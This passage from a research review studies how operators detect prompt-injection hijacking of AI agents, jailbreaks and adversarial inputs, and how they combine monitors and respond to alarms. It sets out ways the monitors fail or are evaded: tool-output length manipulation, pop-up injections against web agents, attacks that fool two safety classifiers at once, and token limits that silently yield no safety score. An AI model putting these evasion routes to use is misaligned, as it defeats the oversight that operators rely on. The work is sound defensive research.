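Their simplest detector uses ten features of behaviour, such as session length and the number of different tools used. A combined detector adds how often the agent used each tool, and a sequence model also uses the order of the calls. Two others use more of the content. One is a version of DriftNet rebuilt from its published design, and the other uses the words in each step.

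The combined detector had an AUROC of 0.879 on AgentDrift, but at an attack rate of 2% its precision was only 0.076. In 1,000 sessions, 20 of them hijacked, it would raise 203 alerts, about 15 of them real. The sequence model's AUROC was only slightly higher, at 0.936, but it would raise just 58 alerts, about 14 of them real.

### Unfamiliar tools reverse the ranking

The second test hid the names of some or all tools to simulate the company replacing them after training. The sequence model went from the best of the three detectors to the worst.

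| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | False-positive rate, all known | False-positive rate, none known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28% | 28% |
| Combined | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19% | 66% |
| Sequence model | 0.936 | 0.674 | 5% | 74% |

The order began to change as the share of tool calls using familiar tools fell from 78% to 48%, so a company could have this problem after replacing only some of its tools. The same reversal appeared when the researchers left one area, such as banking, out of training and then tested on it.

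This happened mostly because the sequence model never saw its special "unknown tool" input during training, so its response to that input was arbitrary. Hiding some tool names at random during training largely fixed this. The retrained sequence model had an AUROC of 0.943 when the tools were familiar and 0.794 when none were, and its false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7%.

### Chance results on a second benchmark

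For the third test, Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on AgentDrift and used them on AgentDojo.

| Detector | AUROC, trained on AgentDrift | AUROC, trained on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Combined | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Sequence model | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Rebuilt DriftNet | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Words in each step | 0.520 | 0.996 |

None of the detectors transferred to AgentDojo did better than chance, although the same designs worked when trained on other AgentDojo tasks. The near-perfect scores within a benchmark came largely from the benchmark's wording. Five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6% of hijacked AgentDojo sessions, 94.7% of failed attacks and no harmless sessions, so a detector could score well by learning those phrases and nothing about hijacked behaviour.

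Another important clue in AgentDrift was the length of tool outputs, which an attacker partly controls. When the researchers changed this length in attacked sessions, the combined detector's true-positive rate fell from 77.1% to 3.3%, and the sequence model's fell from 68.2% to zero. They didn't check whether the changed attacks would still work on an agent.

One monitor, Meta's AlignmentCheck, did transfer. It uses a language model to judge from the user's request and the agent's actions whether the latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. Its input excludes the tool outputs, and therefore the planted text. With the open model Llama 3.3 70B, it had an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo without training on either benchmark. This score may be a little optimistic because Meta had already evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo.

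Most of its alarms would still be false. It flagged 90.0% of hijacked sessions and 17.3% of harmless ones, so if 2% of sessions were attacked, only 9.6% of its alarms would be correct. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 instead, it flagged only 3.8% of harmless AgentDojo sessions, and the share of correct alarms rose to 32%. But on AgentDrift the Claude version flagged 31.3% of harmless sessions and the share was 5.4%, so an operator can't assume that a better result on one set of tasks will hold on another.

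### Retraining on attack pages

An attacker can plant an instruction for a web agent in a pop-up that looks like an ordinary notice. Zhang and colleagues tested WARD-2B, a detector that checks web pages for malicious content, on pop-ups that hid where their buttons led, and it missed nearly all of them. They then retrained it on their attack pages and measured its false alarms on similar pop-ups with legitimate notices.

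| Agent | Attacks that succeeded, before and after | False alarms, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sees only screenshots | 91.5% → 0% | 1.1% → 38.9% |
| Also reads a list of page elements | 87.0% → 0% | 1.1% → 76.7% |

The retrained detector had apparently learned to recognise pop-ups more than attacks. If one pop-up in 1,000 were malicious, fewer than one alarm in 300 would be real, even if the detector caught every attack. The false-alarm rate also rose on harmless pop-ups from another benchmark, from zero to more than 40% for both kinds of agent. The harmless examples in training probably need to resemble the attacks closely, as with Kale and Vishwanath's look-alikes.

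### Why normal behaviour is hard to define

The same tool call, such as sending a file to an outside address, can be right in one session and wrong in another, depending on whether the user asked for it. A monitor can't tell which from a log that leaves out the user's request, and even the request may not be enough if the user wrote "do everything on my list". A monitor that learns only which calls are common will flag an honest user's first unusual task and may miss a hijack that uses everyday tools.

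New tools change what is normal for every user at once. An operator can set a new threshold from recent unlabelled sessions, but Abbasi and colleagues found that this only partly works. In areas left out of training, a threshold based on 200 unlabelled sessions cut the share of harmless sessions flagged by the combined detector from 50%–72% to 22%–31%. When the researchers made the same adjustment for the sequence model, assuming that 2% of sessions were attacks, it caught only 12% to 27% of the attacks.

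A new model version can also change the order of calls or the wording of arguments, even if the tasks and tools stay the same. The hidden states that some monitors read may change too. Abdelnabi and colleagues didn't test whether their classifier still works after the model is trained further. They suggest running it on a separate model that stays fixed while the main one changes. The operator then wouldn't have to retrain the classifier after every update, but the two models might differ in which instructions they follow.

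## How should operators combine the signals and act on an alarm?

Every signal misses some attacks and raises some false alarms, so operators may want to combine several. Suppose two detectors each catch 80% of attacks and flag 1% of harmless inputs. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely.

If the operator acts on an alarm from either detector, the pair misses an attack only when both miss it. It catches 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96% of attacks and flags 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or about 2%, of harmless inputs. If the operator acts only when both raise an alarm, the pair catches 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of attacks and flags only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of harmless inputs. The table applies these rates to a million inputs, of which 1,000 are attacks.

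| Rule | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 800 | 9,990 | 7.4% |
| Either detector | 960 | 19,880 | 4.6% |
| Both detectors | 640 | 100 | 86.5% |

Requiring both detectors to raise an alarm misses a fifth of the attacks that one detector would catch, but removes 99% of its false alarms. When only one of the two raises an alarm, the chance of a real attack is just 1.6%, because the fact that the other did not flag the input is evidence against an attack. Accepting an alarm from any detector becomes less practical as the number of detectors grows, since ten such detectors would together flag 9.6% of harmless inputs.

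### When detectors share blind spots

Detectors often make the same mistakes. Confidence and entropy, for example, come from the same output probabilities, so an attack that makes a model 99% sure of a wrong answer looks normal on both measures. An unusual but honest customer may also set off several detectors at once.

If the detectors are not independent, their individual rates only set limits on the combined rates. Requiring both detectors to fire could catch anywhere from 60% to 80% of attacks and flag up to 1% of harmless inputs. Acting when either fires could catch as few as 80% of attacks, no more than one detector alone. If half the harmless inputs that set off one detector also set off the other, requiring both would flag 0.5% of harmless inputs instead of 0.01%. Assuming the pair still caught 64% of attacks, precision would fall from 86.5% to about 11%.

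*VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) detects attacked images sent to CLIP and achieved very low false-alarm rates by requiring two checks to agree. The system runs each image through CLIP once and records the internal states at several layers. Three small models score these states, and the system averages the scores. A support vector machine, a simple classifier with a flat boundary between clean and attacked images, then uses the same states to label the image. The system raises an alarm only if the average score is above its threshold and the support vector machine labels the image as attacked.

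VoteAlign caught all but one of 3,066 successful PGD attacks (99.97%) and flagged 27 of 100,000 clean photographs. The strongest competing method, TTP, which measures how CLIP responds to padding around the image, caught 95.56% of the attacks and flagged 89 clean photographs. If one image in 1,000 were an attack, about 79% of VoteAlign's alarms would be real, compared with 52% of TTP's. VoteAlign also caught at least 99.48% of images from four other attacks.

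However, these attackers tried to fool only CLIP, not the detector. All of VoteAlign's parts depend on the same internal states, so an adaptive attacker might be able to fool them all at once.

Even without an adaptive attacker, the averaged score and the support vector machine shared many errors. Over ten retrained versions, the score alone flagged about 77 clean photographs in 100,000, the support vector machine alone flagged 48, and the combination flagged 29. If their errors had been independent, the combination would have flagged about one in 2.7 million.

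One well-tuned detector might have done as well as the combination. When Wan and Yang allowed each method at most 30 false alarms and chose the best threshold afterwards, the support vector machine alone missed an average of 0.9 attacks and the combination missed 1.7. The difference is tiny, but an operator should compare any combination with its best single detector at the same false-positive rate.

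### When two classifiers disagree

A large gap between two safety classifiers' scores can also be a warning sign, because an attack designed to fool one may not fool the other. Leong tested this with 49 attacked prompts that the DeBERTa classifier scored as safe. Comparing its scores with Llama Guard's flagged 37 of them (75.5%). When random strings of the same length replaced the attack strings, the comparison flagged only 12.2% of the prompts, so gibberish alone does not explain the result.

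Comparing DeBERTa with Text-Moderation, a classifier of the same design, exposed 46 of the 49. Using both comparisons exposed 48, and adding a third classifier exposed no more. A different design therefore gave no clear advantage in this small test. Whether the attacker has targeted the second classifier may matter more.

Leong set each threshold so that 5% of clean inputs would exceed it. If harmless traffic exceeded the thresholds equally often and one prompt in 1,000 were a successful attack, only about 1.5% of the alarms from the Llama Guard comparison would be real. With GPT-4o mini, a general-purpose language model, as the second classifier, about 11% would be real at the same attack rate, because it flagged 41 of the 49 attacked prompts and only 7 of 1,000 harmless ones. But it flagged only 31 of the 49 when the prompts were in Spanish.

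Disagreement between two classifiers can't reveal an attack when both give the same answer. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1, disagreement flagged only one of 50 harmful prompts. These misses were not dangerous because both models generally scored the prompts as harmful, so the main classifier could block them without help.

The danger is that both classifiers wrongly score a prompt as safe. In another experiment, an attacker with full access to two closely related versions of DeBERTa achieved this on 11 of 20 prompts. Some of these had been scored as safe by one of the classifiers before the attack. The attacker succeeded on six of the 13 prompts that both had originally scored as harmful.

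### What a false alarm costs

An operator can respond to the same alarm in several ways, with very different consequences if the alarm is false.

| Response | When it helps | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the answer | One suspicious input | An honest user gets no answer |
| Send it to a person | Rare cases with high stakes | Staff time and a delay |
| Ask a second model | Frequent alarms | Computing time and a short delay |
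| Limit the account | A suspicious series of queries | An honest customer loses some or all service |
| Recalibrate the monitor | A harmless change in traffic | Time spent checking the new data |
| Restore an earlier model | Suspected poisoning | Users lose recent improvements and fixes |

Recalibrating the monitor is often the right response to a false alarm, but it does more damage when the alarm is real, because the monitor may learn to treat the attack as normal.

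Suppose a response prevents harm worth H when the alarm is real and costs C when it is false. Acting is worthwhile on average if the precision p satisfies

p > C / (C + H)

If an attack would cause $500 of damage and withholding an answer from an honest user costs $5, the operator should withhold the answer whenever precision is above 1%. If wrongly closing an account costs $2,000, the operator should close it only when precision is above 80%. In the opening example, an alarm from one detector would justify withholding the answer but not closing the account. Alarms from two independent detectors would justify either.

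At three minutes per alarm, people would need about 540 hours to review the 10,790 alarms from one detector in that example. If the alarms all came in one day, the operator would need 67 people working eight-hour shifts. Requiring both detectors to raise an alarm would cut the work to 37 hours. Too many false alarms can also make people careless. The UK tax authority, HMRC, warns in its software standards that spurious alerts make real ones less likely to get proper attention.

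Running a slow detector only on inputs that a fast one has flagged gives the same result as running both on every input and requiring both to flag it, but the slow detector checks 10,790 inputs instead of a million.

A second model also adds delay. In Leong's test, GPT-4o mini typically took 0.67 seconds, and running GPT-4.1 after it brought the total to 1.83 seconds. Leong estimates that running both at once would take about 1.2 seconds.

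Limits on output length can make the second model fail unnoticed, because reasoning models use some of their allowed tokens on hidden reasoning before they answer. With a limit of 16 tokens, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no safety score for any of 100 prompts. With a limit of 500, they scored nearly all of them and perfectly separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. If the operator's software treated a missing score as "safe", the lower limit would let every attack through without an error message.

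The token limit also has to be high enough for harmful prompts. With o3, a limit of 46 tokens was enough to get a score for half of the harmless prompts, but half of the attacked harmful prompts needed 117. An operator who tested the limit only on harmless prompts could therefore choose one that fails mainly on attacks.

Temporary limits on an account do less harm than closing it. Withholding answers makes underconfidence attacks more damaging because honest users get no service. Restoring an earlier model won't stop a jailbreak that also works on that version or remove a backdoor that was already there.

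Leong suggests the following responses for an operator who has a drift monitor and two safety classifiers.

| Drift alarm | Main classifier | Second classifier | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Harmful | Harmful | Block as usual |
| Yes | Harmful | Harmful | Investigate the drift and label a sample |
| No | Safe | Harmful, score at least 0.99 | Escalate as a suspected attack |
| No | Safe | Harmful, score 0.5 to 0.99 | Send to a person |
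| Yes | Safe | Harmful | Block or escalate |
| No | Safe | Safe | Accept the main classifier's decision |

Leong calls these rules of thumb and did not validate them. They also don't cover cases where the drift alarm goes off but both classifiers score the prompt as safe. An attack that evades both classifiers could produce this result, so a person should probably check a sample of such prompts.

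### Recalibration that fails without an error

Leong also tested a system that tries to adapt automatically after a drift alarm. It uses conformal prediction, which outputs a set of labels that should include the correct one 90% of the time. When traffic changes, the system gives more weight to the old calibration examples that most resemble the new inputs. To find them, it trains a simple model to distinguish old inputs from new ones using the safety classifier's internal representations.

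This failed for three of the four safety classifiers. Each representation contained hundreds or thousands of numbers, but there were only a few hundred examples, so the simple model could separate old examples from new ones perfectly. None of the old examples resembled the new ones, so the system gave them all the same minimum weight. The table shows how often the set included the correct label when the traffic changed to reworded harmful prompts.

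| Classifier | Before the change | After, without reweighting | After, with reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 36.5% | 37% |
| Llama Guard | 89% | 17.5% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19% | 19.5% |

The test was harder than the method was designed for. All the calibration examples were harmless and all the new prompts were harmful, so the labels changed as well as the inputs. But the system gave no warning that its reweighting had failed to have any effect.

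An operator can check for this failure by calculating the effective sample size from the weights w:

ESS = (Σ_i w_i)² / Σ_i w_i²

The highest possible value is 300, which occurs when all 300 examples have equal weight. A high value is usually reassuring, but after a large change in traffic it can mean that the system hasn't adapted. Compressing each representation to 32 numbers largely fixed the problem when the new traffic was public jailbreak prompts. The share of sets with the correct label rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Leong didn't measure this improvement on other kinds of traffic.

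Simply resetting the alarm threshold worked better for a drift monitor faced with varied harmless prompts, cutting the false-alarm rate from 23.4% to 2.6%. But the operator has to know that the new data are harmless, so people need to label a sample before the operator changes the threshold.

### What official guidance requires

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary. For anyone following it, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. Principle 12 covers monitoring, and other principles cover the response to an attack.

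| Measure | Status in the Code |
|---|---|
| Log system and user actions (Principle 12) | Required |
| Analyse the logs for anomalies, security breaches and unexpected behaviour (Principle 12) | Recommended |
| Monitor the model's internal states where this helps security (Principle 12) | Recommended |
| Track performance for sudden or gradual changes (Principle 12) | Recommended |
| Control outside access to the model, for example with rate limits | Required of developers who offer such access |
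| Create, test and maintain plans for incidents and recovery | Required |
| Make sure a known good state can be restored | Recommended |

An operator could therefore meet the only firm requirement of Principle 12 by keeping logs, even if nobody analysed them. The Code doesn't name a detection method or set a maximum false-positive rate.

The UK government intended the Code to help create an international standard. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), a European standard also known as EN 304 223, has the same 13 principles, including one on monitoring. It also requires access controls and plans for incidents and recovery, and recommends being able to restore a known good state. Estonia's national catalogue lists no directive or regulation for the standard, so its "shall" requirements probably don't create legal duties by themselves.

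*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), NIST report AI 800-4, describes a gap that neither the Code nor the standard fills. The report draws on 87 papers and on workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US federal agencies, and it sets no requirements. Participants said that trusted standards for monitoring methods and tools were lacking, and some were unsure what to do once a monitor had found an anomaly. They also mentioned the cost of human review and the difficulty of hiring qualified staff.

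### Evidence from real attacks

Nearly all the evidence on uncertainty, confidence and explanations comes from staged attacks. Even the TraceAegis trial at a technology company used attacks the researchers staged. Such tests can compare detectors, but they can't show how often a signal catches real attackers.

Anthropic's account of companies copying its Claude models is one of the clearest public reports of detection in real use. It supports monitoring sequences of queries and links between accounts, but it doesn't show that a rise in entropy or a change in feature attributions would have exposed the copying.

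Successful detections may also go unreported. Participants in the NIST workshops said that companies have little incentive to report incidents and that much of the relevant information is proprietary. Rao and colleagues add that incident databases use different criteria and that security teams may lack the expertise to recognise an attack on an AI system. A shortage of public cases is therefore weak evidence about whether the signals work, as are good results on staged attacks.

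Operators can collect some evidence themselves by recording what caused each alarm. Measuring missed attacks is harder. If one input in 1,000 is an attack and the monitor misses 20% of them, staff would have to check about 5,000 unflagged inputs to find one missed attack. Sending 100 test attacks through the system takes much less work and would let operators estimate the detection rate to within about eight percentage points, but only for the kinds of attack they tested.
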